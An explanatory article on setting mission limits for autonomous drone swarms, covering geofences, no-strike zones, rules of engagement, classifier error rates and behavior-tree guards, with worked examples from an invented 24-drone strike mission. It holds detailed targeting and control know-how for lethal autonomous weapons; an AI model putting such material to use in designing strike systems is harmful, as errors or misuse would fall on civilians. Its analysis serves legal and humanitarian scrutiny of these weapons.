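# Geofences, no-strike zones and engagement rules as limits on drone swarm missions

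## What a mission limit on a drone swarm is

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share a task, exchange data with one another and take orders as a group. A mission limit is a rule that people set before launch on where, when, against what or how often the swarm may act. A commander can set such limits instead of approving each strike. Within them, software on the aircraft works out which drone searches where, which one attacks and when.

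### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Soldiers, engineers and journalists use the word "swarm" loosely, and NATO had no official definition in 2022. That year, two officers at its Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Kalkar, Germany, proposed one. *Defining the Swarm* (2022) describes a swarm as a formation of several entities whose coordinated behaviour serves an objective. An observer on the ground can apply this definition by watching how the aircraft move, without knowing anything about their software. Anyone who has to set limits on a swarm needs to know more, above all how it receives orders. The officers assume that a human will control the functions of the whole swarm and not the individual aircraft.

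The model for coordination without a leader comes from flocking animals. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* lists three rules followed by simulated birds called boids: stay close to the others, do not bump into them, and fly at about their speed. A thousand boids that follow these rules look like a flock, although none of them has a plan of the flock. If no single drone has information about the whole swarm, none can check whether the swarm as a whole is obeying a limit.

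Drones must cooperate to count as a swarm; flying many at once is not enough. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, 117 partly autonomous drones attacked Russian strategic bombers, but each had its own preprogrammed target and did not need to communicate with the rest. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, calls the raid only "swarm-like" in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that well-known attacks on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields were not swarms because the drones did not cooperate. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov complains that people routinely use "swarm" for Russia's large salvos of Shahed one-way attack drones.

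Some weapons fall in between. The Economist describes two in an article that also appeared in The Straits Times as *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, in service for more than 20 years, can fly in a salvo in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. Russia's V2U drones have wings of different colours that mark their place in the queue, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, taking its followers with it.

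When drones fly singly, a pilot or route planner chooses each one's target. In a swarm, people assign a task to the group and software divides the work, so no person decides which drone will strike what. The limits have to cover every way the software might divide the work.

### Swarms in use in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented systems are small and Ukrainian. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on software from the company Swarmer. An operator marks a search area. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, and the others attack. The software sets the order and the moment of release. Three people do work that would otherwise take nine. Missions typically involved three drones, some units had launched eight, and the company had tested groups of 25.

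Other firms divide the work differently. With Pasika, from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, drones fly themselves to an area and orbit there until the operator names targets. With Nemyx, from the American company Auterion, the operator selects targets and the drones attack them in priority order, with another drone taking over if one is lost. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns five bombers to one pilot. Cargo units have adopted the same pattern. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes how the operator marks an area and software plans collision-free routes for the group, with manual control only in the final minutes.

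Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), a Russian state media report, relays the state corporation Rostec's claim that one operator can control up to ten drones that share target data. On 12 November 2026 the US Army launched 18 strike drones from a ground robot at a range in Germany. According to 24tv.ua's *Американский наземный робот запустил рой из 18 дронов-камикадзе*, a Ukrainian news report, the Army did not disclose how the operator and the software divided the work.

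These accounts can give an exaggerated picture of swarm use. Tollast prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for today's technology and judges that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told AFP that drone swarms were still being tested (*Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, The Standard). Fink and Westlake (2026) report in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. However, Alex Fink runs Swarmer's US business, so he has an interest in the number, and missions supported by the software are not necessarily attacks by cooperating drones.

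The accounts also leave some doubt about when a human chooses the target. Swarmer's other chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, described an operator who sets a search area and orders an attack once the drones have located the target. Fink told AFP that either pilots take manual control once the drones arrive, or operators select targets for the drones to strike. Fink does not want the software to judge what counts as a valid target. If that holds in practice, mission limits supplement human approval but do not yet replace it.

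### Why a commander would set limits in advance

The pressure to replace operator approval comes first from jamming, which drowns out radio signals and so prevents a drone from receiving an approval. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, described in Salon a Ukrainian drone that struck a probable Russian tank in November 2025 after losing contact with its operator. The operator had already selected the target, and onboard guidance completed the attack. Some V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered in late 2025 had no external communications equipment at all, so only restrictions carried on board could limit their actions.

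Swarms make the problem worse, because the drones may be able to keep working together after their commander loses contact with them. Swarmer's drones, for example, coordinate over short distances, which leaves them less exposed to jamming.

Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. At that rate, 24 drones flown individually would occupy as many as 144 people, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. A National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika had helped stop massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to halt. One person who had to study and approve every target for two dozen drones would soon become the slowest part of the system.

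None of this settles whether a commander may do without approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to use another feasible weapon or method if it leaves time for human intervention and so reduces harm to civilians. On this view, using a weapon too fast for human intervention does not excuse an attacker from precautions that a slower weapon would have allowed.

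### An invented mission and five kinds of limit

In a hypothetical mission, a swarm of 24 drones flying at 25 m/s searches a 6 km by 4 km area for 45 minutes. The drones may engage only armoured vehicles, and they may not strike anything within 500 m of a hospital inside the area. The swarm may make at most six engagements in total and at most two in any square kilometre. An engagement is one use of force by one drone against one target.

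The area measures 24 square kilometres, so there is one drone per square kilometre. A drone crosses the long side in four minutes and covers 500 m in 20 seconds. No human approves the individual strikes, so the swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.

| Kind of limit | What it fixes | In the invented mission |
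|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the swarm may fly and where its weapons may take effect | Search area of 6 km by 4 km; no strike within 500 m of the hospital |
| Time | When permission to act begins and ends | 45 minutes |
| Type of target | Which class of object the swarm may attack | Armoured vehicles only |
| Number of engagements | How often the swarm may use force | Six in all, two in any square kilometre |
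| Conditions for using force | What else must be true at the moment of a strike | None |

These five kinds of limit closely follow the restrictions on targets, duration, area, number of engagements and situations of use that the ICRC wants states to write into a treaty. The ICRC (2026) has since repeated the list in a shorter statement. Treaties already set similar limits on older weapons. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their user had lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with explosive submunitions from its ban only if they carry fewer than ten and meet conditions on targeting and self-destruction.

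A drone can check its position and the time with its own navigation system and clock, and a target's type with its camera, though less reliably. To check a limit on the swarm's number of engagements, however, it has to know what the other 23 drones have done. Such a rule is a collective limit, one on the swarm's total behaviour that no drone can check alone.

The fifth kind requires the most judgement. Armed forces set out many such conditions in their rules of engagement, which are a command's orders on when and how its forces may use force. A commander might forbid a strike while people on foot are near the vehicle or if its crew shows any sign of surrender. The ICRC's version is much stricter and would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. The invented mission would fail that test because of the hospital.

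It would also depart from most current practice. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time. Many of these weapons do not move. A swarm that roams for 45 minutes over an area with a hospital in it, perhaps out of contact, has few of those safeguards. The mission limits have to make up for the missing ones, which is very difficult with only a few numbers.

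### Keep-out geofences and no-strike zones

Geofences and no-strike zones look alike on a map but limit different things. A geofence is a boundary in map coordinates that limits an aircraft's position. Software must keep the aircraft inside the boundary (a keep-in geofence) or outside it (a keep-out geofence). A no-strike zone is an area where no weapon effect may fall, whether or not aircraft may fly over it.

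The software checks the drone's position to enforce a keep-out geofence and the weapon's aim point to enforce a no-strike zone. Let d(x) be the shortest distance from a point x to the hospital's outer wall. A 500 m keep-out geofence requires d(p) ≥ 500 m throughout the flight, where p is the drone's position. A 500 m no-strike zone places no condition on p but restricts the aim point a. If the weapon can miss by e metres and its fragments can travel r metres, the software must reject every aim point for which d(a) is less than 500 + e + r. With invented values of 10 m for the miss and 40 m for the fragments, the nearest permissible aim point is 550 m from the wall.

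If a planner enters the hospital as a keep-out geofence when the commander meant a no-strike zone, no drone may fly over the hospital even to look, which is stricter than the commander intended. The fence also does not prevent some strikes that the commander wanted to rule out. A drone 510 m from the wall is outside the fence, but a munition that it releases while flying towards the hospital keeps moving forward as it falls. At 25 m/s, four seconds of fall can carry it up to 100 m, well inside the ground that the commander meant to protect. For a one-way attack drone, which is itself the munition, the two rules are more alike, though a fence that limits where the aircraft flies still takes no account of its fragments.

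### How a limit can fail

People can choose a limit badly or write it down wrongly, the swarm can fail to keep it, and events can overtake it.

A badly chosen limit can allow a harmful strike even when the swarm obeys it. In the invented mission, striking an armoured vehicle with a family sheltering beside it, 600 m from the hospital, would satisfy every rule, and the flight log would show no breach. Operators can also choose the wrong area. McAuliffe writes that in a July 2026 strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians, operators picked the target area and software picked the final aim point.

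Writing errors make the file that the drones load differ from what the commander intended. Planners may take the hospital's position from a no-strike list, a military's register of protected places and objects that its forces must not attack. Suppose the entry gives one coordinate, at the centre of grounds that extend 200 m in each direction. Software that measures 500 m from that coordinate protects only 300 m beyond the wall. The drones keep the limit as written, so the log again records no violation.

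Enforcement fails when the limit is right but the aircraft break it anyway. False navigation signals can make a drone's software misjudge its position, and a camera system can mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. Limits on the whole swarm can also fail when drones are in poor contact. If the limit is six strikes and five have been made, two drones may each count five and both strike, making seven. Networks do fail in practice. Swarmer's drones, for example, at one stage exchanged so much data that they overloaded theirs. Runtime assurance is a partial remedy, in which a simple, checked monitor takes over from a complex controller before a limit is broken.

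A limit that is correct at launch can also become wrong during the mission. The ICRC sees a significant risk that changes on the ground will invalidate the legal judgements the user made at activation, and expects the risk to grow with the size of the area and the length of the operation. Fink and Westlake, who favour swarms, concede that once communications begin to fail there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence. Armed forces do have procedures for updating their information, such as an instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) that covers how staff nominate and verify entries on the no-strike list, change an entry's status and distribute the list. But in the invented mission, an aid group might open a clinic in a school 20 minutes after launch, and headquarters might add it to the list at once. If jamming has cut the link, the swarm will fly the remaining 25 minutes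 with the old list.

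## Turning orders and law into conditions a machine can check

Software on a drone can check a rule only if the rule compares something the drone can measure or look up with a value that people set before launch. A ban on strikes within 500 m of a hospital fits this form, but a ban on strikes that cause excessive harm does not. Commanders and lawyers write most of their rules for people, who can interpret what the wording leaves open. A planner preparing a swarm mission has to translate those rules into conditions the software can check, and some rules lose much of their meaning when translated.

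### Where the rules come from

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets the outermost limits. The principle of distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives, and requires them to spare soldiers who are surrendering or defenceless because of wounds. The principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The principle of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians.

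Lawyers disagree on what counts as one attack when a weapon can strike several times. In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. On this reading, the commander of the example swarm must judge all its possible strikes at launch. Each must be lawful whichever vehicle triggers it, and wherever in the 24 square kilometres and whenever in the 45 minutes it happens, allowing for changes the commander could reasonably foresee.

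Rules of engagement apply in addition to the law and can be stricter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued their *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) for US operations worldwide, and commands add rules for particular theatres and missions. The US Department of War claims in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) that its forces routinely follow policies that protect civilians more than the law requires.

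### How the US military records protected places

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), instruction CJCSI 3160.01B, describes in some detail how the US military turns legal protection into data. It is public but no longer in force. Its number is easy to confuse with that of a 2007 manual, CJCSM 3160.01B, which the first edition of the instruction replaced in 2009. Edition A followed in 2012. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the combatant commands, which run US military operations, use edition C, which is classified. The procedures described here are from the 2015 edition, and those in edition C may differ in detail.

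Under the 2015 instruction, each protected facility has a database record with a five-digit code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital, 43420 for a clinic or 49610 for an ordinary school. Category I covers the most sensitive facilities, including medical sites, schools, places of worship, refugee camps, embassies and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. Category II covers the rest, such as homes, markets, stadiums and food stores. An entry on the no-strike list must give at least the country, an identification number, the record's status, the function code, a name, the coordinates and how analysts derived them.

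The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want commands to encourage producers of these records to supply a polygon of the site's outline and an estimate of how long it will be occupied. In the invented hospital example, a polygon would let software measure 500 m from the edge of the grounds instead of from the single coordinate at the centre.

A machine can check these records easily, but a site can lose its protection. A school loses it if troops store weapons there. A hospital loses it only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the other side has ignored it. A commander makes that decision, and staff then add a second function code to the record. No drone could make the decision in flight, and in the invented mission none has to, because the 500 m zone stays in force whatever happens inside the hospital. A planner can often make a rule checkable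 by making it stricter than the law.

Analysts also predict, before a strike, how much harm it will do to people and things near the target. The US military calls this collateral damage estimation and builds it around five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
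4. How many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

Software can answer the second question with geometry if its records are complete. The fourth also has a numerical answer, because the last of the method's five levels of analysis estimates casualties with the help of population density tables. The first question calls for a yes or no, but the instruction defines identification as accurate enough "to support an engagement decision" without giving a probability, so someone who programs a swarm has to supply one. The fifth question has no formula, and commanders answer it using the casualty estimate.

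### Which rules become a test on data

To turn a rule into an onboard check, a planner has to decide what the software measures, what value it compares that with, when it does so and what it does if data are missing. For the hospital, the software measures the distance from the aim point to the outline and compares it with 550 m, which allows for misses and fragments. It checks immediately before the drone commits to the attack and refuses the attack if the drone has no trustworthy position. How the software handles missing data matters as much as the 550 m limit, because a careless programmer could let a missing value count as permission.

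| Rule | Test that software can run | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 45 minutes | Compare the clock with an end time | Very little |
| Stay inside the search area | Compare the drone's position with a boundary | Navigation errors |
| No weapon effects within 500 m of the hospital | Compare the aim point's distance with 550 m | Errors in the outline |
| At most six engagements | Compare a shared count with six | Strikes by drones out of contact |
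| Armoured vehicles only | Compare a classifier's score with a threshold | Look-alikes, and armoured vehicles that are not lawful targets |
| Fewer than a set number of civilian casualties | Compare an estimate with that number | People who are not where the tables put them |
| Spare anyone who is surrendering | None agreed | |
| Attack only those who show hostile intent | None agreed | |
| Cause no excessive harm | None agreed | |

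Engineers could also train a classifier to produce a score for the last three rows, but they would have no way to check whether the score was right. After a test flight, anyone can walk up to a vehicle and see whether it has armour. No such check exists for hostile intent, which is roughly a sign that someone is about to use force. A classifier trained on labelled videos would reproduce the labellers' opinions, and its test accuracy would measure how often it agreed with them.

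Surrender is hard for a machine to check, even though its signs seem easy to see. A camera can find a white flag, but states disagree on what the flag means. The ICRC counts Belgium and France among those that take it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands can also look, to a sensor, much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. Similarly, two civilians stealing weapons from a military base may look identical, but in the ICRC's example, one who steals for personal gain keeps civilian protection, while one who steals to help the enemy loses it for as long as the participation lasts.

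The ICRC concludes that such judgements cannot be turned into formulas in a target profile, the stored description that a weapon matches against its surroundings. It admits that they are already complex for humans. This weakens any claim that people would make them well, but it doesn't weaken the narrower point that a planner has nothing reliable to write into the profile.

US forces once had a partial numerical substitute for judging whether harm was excessive. If a strike's expected civilian casualties exceeded the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, it needed approval from a higher level. A swarm could easily compare a casualty estimate with such a cut-off. The Pentagon dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended such numbers, saying they force commanders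 to discuss what harm is acceptable.

The comparison would still cover only expected civilian harm, which is half of proportionality. Two expected deaths might be lawful in a strike that halts an assault and unlawful in a strike on one parked vehicle, and there is no unit for converting military advantage into lives. The advantage also changes during a mission. Destroying the sixth tank of a unit that has begun to retreat may gain much less than destroying the first.

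The casualty estimate itself is also not well tested. A 2010 Joint Staff study recommended checking the estimation tools against real-world data, and a 2018 follow-up study repeated the recommendation, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2018 study, told the publication that predicted and actual damage differ. The Pentagon replied that its process is rigorous and that it does not need statistics on how the tools perform in operations.

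Such statistics would be hard to collect in any case. The Department of War judged that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians. The units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites, because the areas were contested.

### A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time

"Armoured vehicles only" has a test, and people can measure how often the test is wrong. What the error rate means for a mission is easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier finds 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, and that the search area contains 10 armoured and 490 civilian vehicles. The share of its detections that are correct is:

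correct share = (0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 490) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 9.8) ≈ 0.49

The swarm would detect about 9.5 armoured vehicles and 9.8 civilian ones. Slightly more than half of its strikes would therefore be wrong, although a commander who reads "95%" on a data sheet may expect one in twenty. If the software treated all detections alike and used all six engagements, about three would hit civilian vehicles, and the chance that all six would hit armour is below 2%.

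If the area held 250 armoured and 250 civilian vehicles, 98% of the same classifier's detections would be correct. Many are wrong here because civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones 49 to 1, so 2% of the civilian vehicles is more than 95% of the armoured ones. A manufacturer therefore cannot give one share of correct detections that holds for every battlefield. Someone has to estimate the traffic in the search area, and that estimate can be badly wrong if, for example, people begin to flee through the area.

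A planner can raise the score that a vehicle must reach to be flagged. For 95% of detections in this area to be correct while the swarm still finds 95% of the armoured vehicles, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. But a higher threshold also misses more real targets. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% but the swarm found only 60% of the armoured vehicles, it would flag six of them and, on average, half a civilian vehicle, so about 92% of its detections would be correct.

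The figures also assume one look at each vehicle, but 24 drones searching for 45 minutes would take many. If the drones looked at each vehicle ten times, with independent errors, and treated any single match as enough to attack, they would flag about 18% of the civilian vehicles, or about 90. If they instead looked twice and required both looks to match, they would flag 0.2 civilian vehicles on average and still find nine of the ten armoured ones.

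Requiring confirmation of a target seems to solve the problem of misidentification only if the errors are independent. A tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle to one drone will probably resemble one to the next drone with the same software. A different kind of sensor would provide a better check than another look with the same one.

In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against military vehicles of a certain type is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A commander who had done this calculation would expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, so activating the weapon would be indiscriminate by that standard.

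### Objects that are military by nature

The ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Legally, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a hill can become one by its location, a bridge by its purpose when enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use while soldiers live there. In every case, the object must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

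The argument for the restriction is that a target's legal status can change between launch and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus could be a lawful target only while it carried the troops, but its shape, heat and speed are the same afterwards, so a target profile that matched it before would still match it. A tank's legal status seldom changes in this way, so a commander's judgement at launch is more likely to still be correct at the strike.

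Sensors are less likely to confuse a target with civilian objects if it is purpose-built military equipment. In the ICRC's comparison, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to an enemy submarine's signature, but a weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers could strike civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

The ICRC has argued for this restriction since 2021, in a position reprinted in ICRC (2022). The December 2025 negotiating text included the restriction, but the draft report that states discussed in 2026 omits it.

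The invented mission already obeys the restriction and would still flag 9.8 civilian vehicles. A "by nature" rule governs which profile a planner may load, but not what the profile will match once the drones are in the air. The legal status of military equipment can also change. A tank on a plinth in a town square is a monument, a category in the US no-strike codes. An abandoned tank may offer no military advantage, and attacking one whose crew is climbing out with raised hands endangers people the law protects.

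### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules argue that existing law is enough. It applies to attacks with any weapon, and the states party to the main treaty forum on the subject reaffirmed in 2019 that it covers autonomous ones. They argue that a commander who launches a swarm without being able to foresee what it will hit already breaks the law. The ICRC's own analysis supports this argument, since it finds the base-rate mission unlawful without any new treaty. It also considers that swarms with machine learning whose behaviour a commander cannot reasonably anticipate would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

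Opponents can also argue that a "by nature" rule would forbid some lawful attacks. For example, ammunition trucks on a road that civilians cannot reach are military objectives by use, and a commander might be quite sure of their status.

ICRC (2026) replies that the law already restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". It argues that new rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. The Department of War reports that it complies with the law and follows stricter policies as well, but it is describing US strikes in general, in most of which a human chooses the target.

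The two sides differ less for someone who writes mission limits than the debate suggests, because neither existing law nor the proposed "by nature" rule sets a false-alarm rate above which a classifier becomes unlawful. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but without a set rate, one command could launch and another decline on the same figures. The "by nature" rule would add clarity by settling which types of object a planner may choose as targets.

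### What the example mission leaves out

The most basic omission is whose vehicles the swarm may attack. The planner meant enemy vehicles that can still fight, but the file specifies only "armoured vehicles", which also covers the commander's own, those of UN peacekeepers, armoured ambulances, wrecks and monuments. A database of friendly positions could exclude some of these, but only while it is up to date.

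The limits also contain no condition about people. For example, the cap of two engagements per square kilometre allows a second drone to attack a vehicle while its crew is escaping from the first strike. The ICRC raises the related concern that swarms of weapons that target people directly could repeatedly strike soldiers who are already defenceless, leaving no survivors.

Only the hospital has a no-strike zone, although schools, clinics and refugee camps are in the same US category, and homes and markets are also protected. The mission has no way to cancel a strike that is no longer worthwhile, such as one on a unit that has withdrawn. It also includes no information about traffic in the area, which mainly determines the share of wrong strikes.

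A planner could add substitutes that software can check. The file could block a strike if a camera detects anyone within 100 m of the vehicle, block a second strike on the same vehicle, or require a thermal sensor and a camera to agree. Each condition narrows the gap but adds its own errors. For example, a detector that finds 90% of people in the open will miss everyone in a cellar.

The most effective change is to redraw the search area, which requires only coordinates. If the commander leaves out the road that carries most of the 490 civilian vehicles, so that 40 remain, the same classifier makes 0.8 false detections instead of 9.8, and about 92% of its detections are correct. People then make the judgement about civilians before launch, and the drones receive it as a boundary they can check. The judgement holds as long as the traffic stays on the road.

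## Writing a swarm mission as a behavior tree

A condition that software can check limits a drone only if the drone's control program tests it at the right moments. Many robots do this with a behavior tree, a branching program of conditions and actions that the computer re-evaluates many times a second. Game developers devised the format to control computer characters. Roboticists adopted it largely because they could build, test and reuse parts of a tree separately, according to the standard textbook, *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017).

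### How a tree runs

A signal called a tick enters the tree at its top node, the root, at a fixed rate and passes down the branches. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it answers with success, failure or running, which means that it has started something and not finished. At the ends of the branches are conditions, which test something and return success or failure, and actions, which make the robot do something. The nodes in between decide where the tick goes:

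- A sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds if all of them succeed.
- A fallback ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. It fails if all of them fail.
- A parallel node ticks all its children. It succeeds once M of its N children have succeeded, where the designer chooses M, and fails once that has become impossible.

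A condition placed before an action in a sequence is a guard, because the tick cannot reach the action if the condition fails. In the invented mission, a tree with which one drone searches, reports and returns might look like this:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence: work within the limits
│   ├── Condition: search clock is below 45 minutes
│   ├── Condition: position is trustworthy
│   ├── Condition: drone is inside the search area
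│   └── Fallback
│       ├── Sequence
│       │   ├── Condition: a detected vehicle is unreported
│       │   └── Action: report it
│       └── Action: fly one pass of the search strip
└── Action: return to base
```

The computer starts ticking the tree's root when the drone reaches the search area and continues until the drone lands. Suppose the drone has detected nothing after ten minutes. The three guards succeed, the branch for reporting fails because there is nothing to report, and the tick reaches the search action, which returns running. If the camera then detects a vehicle, the next tick goes to the report action and the search stops. At 45 minutes the first guard fails, so the upper branch fails and the tick moves to the return action.

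This tree has no weapon action. If it did, guards before that action would check the distance from the aim point to the hospital, the classifier's score and the number of engagements so far.

### Where guards go wrong

The tree above works as described only if its sequences restart from the first child at every tick, as the textbook's ordinary sequence does. A sequence with memory instead resumes at the child that was running. This avoids repeating steps that the designer knows need no repetition, but it also means that a guard at the front is tested only once.

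Programmers disagree about which of the two to call "Sequence". *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) compares the textbook's names with those in BehaviorTree.CPP, an open-source library. The library's Sequence has memory, so a designer who wants the textbook's version, which has none, must use ReactiveSequence. A planner who copies a tree from the textbook into the library and keeps the name "Sequence" can therefore turn a continuous check into a one-time check.

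A tutorial for the library, ROS's *t04_reactive_sequence.cpp*, demonstrates the difference with a robot that should drive only while its battery is charged. In the expected output, which covers four ticks, the robot checks the battery once under Sequence and four times under ReactiveSequence. A comment in the same file, which uses older node names, instead describes Sequence as checking at every tick. Nav2, a robot navigation package, adds a variant called PipelineSequence, which ticks earlier children again while a later one runs.

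If the upper sequence in the example had memory, the drone would check its clock only at the start of each pass. A pass along the 6 km side takes four minutes, so a drone that began one 30 seconds before the deadline would search for three and a half minutes too long. The same mistake is much worse when the check controls a weapon. Suppose the software checks the distance when a vehicle is 700 m from the hospital and driving towards it at 10 m/s. The vehicle crosses the 550 m limit after 15 seconds. If the drone needs 20 seconds to reach the vehicle, the strike breaks the limit even though the log shows a passed check.

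A guard also has no effect on branches that the tick reaches without passing through it. A planner might put the area condition in front of the search action alone, because the area is where the drone searches. Suppose the report action then keeps the vehicle in view while the drone transmits pictures. If the vehicle drives out of the area, the drone follows it, and at 10 m/s they are 1.8 km outside after three minutes. Reusing parts of trees makes this mistake more likely, because a subtree from an earlier mission has only its own guards.

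Finally, when a guard fails, the tree has to stop any action already running. Ghiorzi and colleagues describe a halt signal for this and assume that actions respond within one tick. At an illustrative rate of ten ticks a second, a drone flying at 25 m/s covers 2.5 m between ticks, which is a small error. But the programmer of each action has to make the halt work, and a halt cannot recall a munition that has left the aircraft. Other cases are undefined. When researchers at LAAS, a French robotics laboratory, translated trees into a formal language, they had to decide whether branches still running under a finished parallel node should stop or continue.

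### Guards at the root or outside the tree

The example tree avoids the second mistake because its guards sit above both searching and reporting. If the planner put every guard at the root, above all the actions, the area guard would also forbid the return flight, since the base is outside the search area, and the drone would have no permitted action. The planner therefore has to choose a level for each limit separately. The area limit belongs above searching and reporting, a keep-out geofence should also cover the return, and a ban on strikes near the hospital should cover everything.

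A guard that the computer tests at every tick must also be quick. The whole tree waits while a node runs, so Ghiorzi and colleagues require conditions to take a negligible part of the tick. A condition that had to query 23 other drones for their engagement counts would stall the tree, so in practice it would read a number stored on board, which may be out of date.

Constant checking can also make a drone switch back and forth. If the drone crosses the northern edge of the area and the base lies to the south, it turns for home, re-enters the area, resumes its search and may cross the edge again. The planner can stop this by making the drone remember its decision to return. Memory is useful here, even though it disabled the guards earlier.

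The alternative is runtime assurance, which puts the monitor outside the mission program. The case for this is stronger when software may change the tree during the mission. *A hybrid approach based on swarm intelligence and behavior trees*, published in February 2026 by Zgurovsky, Zaychenko and colleagues, describes a simulated drone swarm in which each drone runs its own tree under a planner for the whole swarm. An onboard module can restructure the tree if drones are lost, roles change or communications fail. Restructuring might remove a guard inside the tree, but it would leave an outside monitor in place.

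Adding the monitor also means that two programs contain the limits, and someone has to keep the two copies identical. Unless a programmer connects the programs, the tree gets no information about what the monitor has blocked, so an action could keep returning "running" while the drone does something else.

### Choosing from a library of tactics

An operator in the field would rarely draw a tree by hand. Engineers can write, test and store tactics in advance, and the operator then picks one and fills in the details. The best-known public attempt at this is OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 aircraft and ground robots in cities, and it invited outside teams to contribute tactics to a shared collection.

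Raytheon BBN was one of the two companies that built OFFSET's swarm systems. *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* (Beal, 2012), written by an engineer there five years before the programme began, describes what such an operator might see. The swarm appears on a map, and the operator selects drones by region, by unit or one at a time. The operator can then split them into units, hand a unit to another operator, or set a property of a unit, such as its position, density or shape. Beal showed examples with a simulated swarm of 100 vehicles.

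In this design, the operator's commands pass through lower layers that keep the vehicles from colliding and send them to refuel or get repairs when needed. Vehicles carry out an order only as far as these needs allow. Beal designed these layers to keep the vehicles safe, but the arrangement suggests that mission limits should go there too. If a commander issued a limit as an ordinary order to the whole swarm, a later order to one unit could override it, because the order to the most specific unit takes priority. A limit in the lower layers would apply to both orders.

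Beal also proposed showing the operator one figure for a whole unit, such as its average fuel. This keeps the display readable, but averages are a bad way to monitor limits because they can hide a single violation. If 23 drones are 1,000 m inside a boundary and one is 100 m outside it, the average distance is still about 950 m inside.

A different approach gives the operator more control over what the software may decide. *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation* (Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström, 2013) develops task specification trees, whose parts different aircraft can carry out. In one example, the operator asks for a scan of an area from a height of 30 to 50 m, after which the aircraft may land at two of four bases or in an alternate area. The software settles the remaining details within those limits, and it can check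 before launch whether the aircraft can carry out the mission. Each construct also has a formal definition, so users and programmers cannot read it in two ways, as they can with "Sequence". Doherty and colleagues ran a prototype on their laboratory's aircraft.

None of this ensures that a tested tactic will keep the whole swarm within a limit. *Swarm Engineering*, an article from the optics society SPIE, reports that engineers still have no reliable way to guarantee what a swarm does by directing its individual drones. John Sauter of SoarTech, a company that has developed tactics for air and ground robots in cities, works on this problem.

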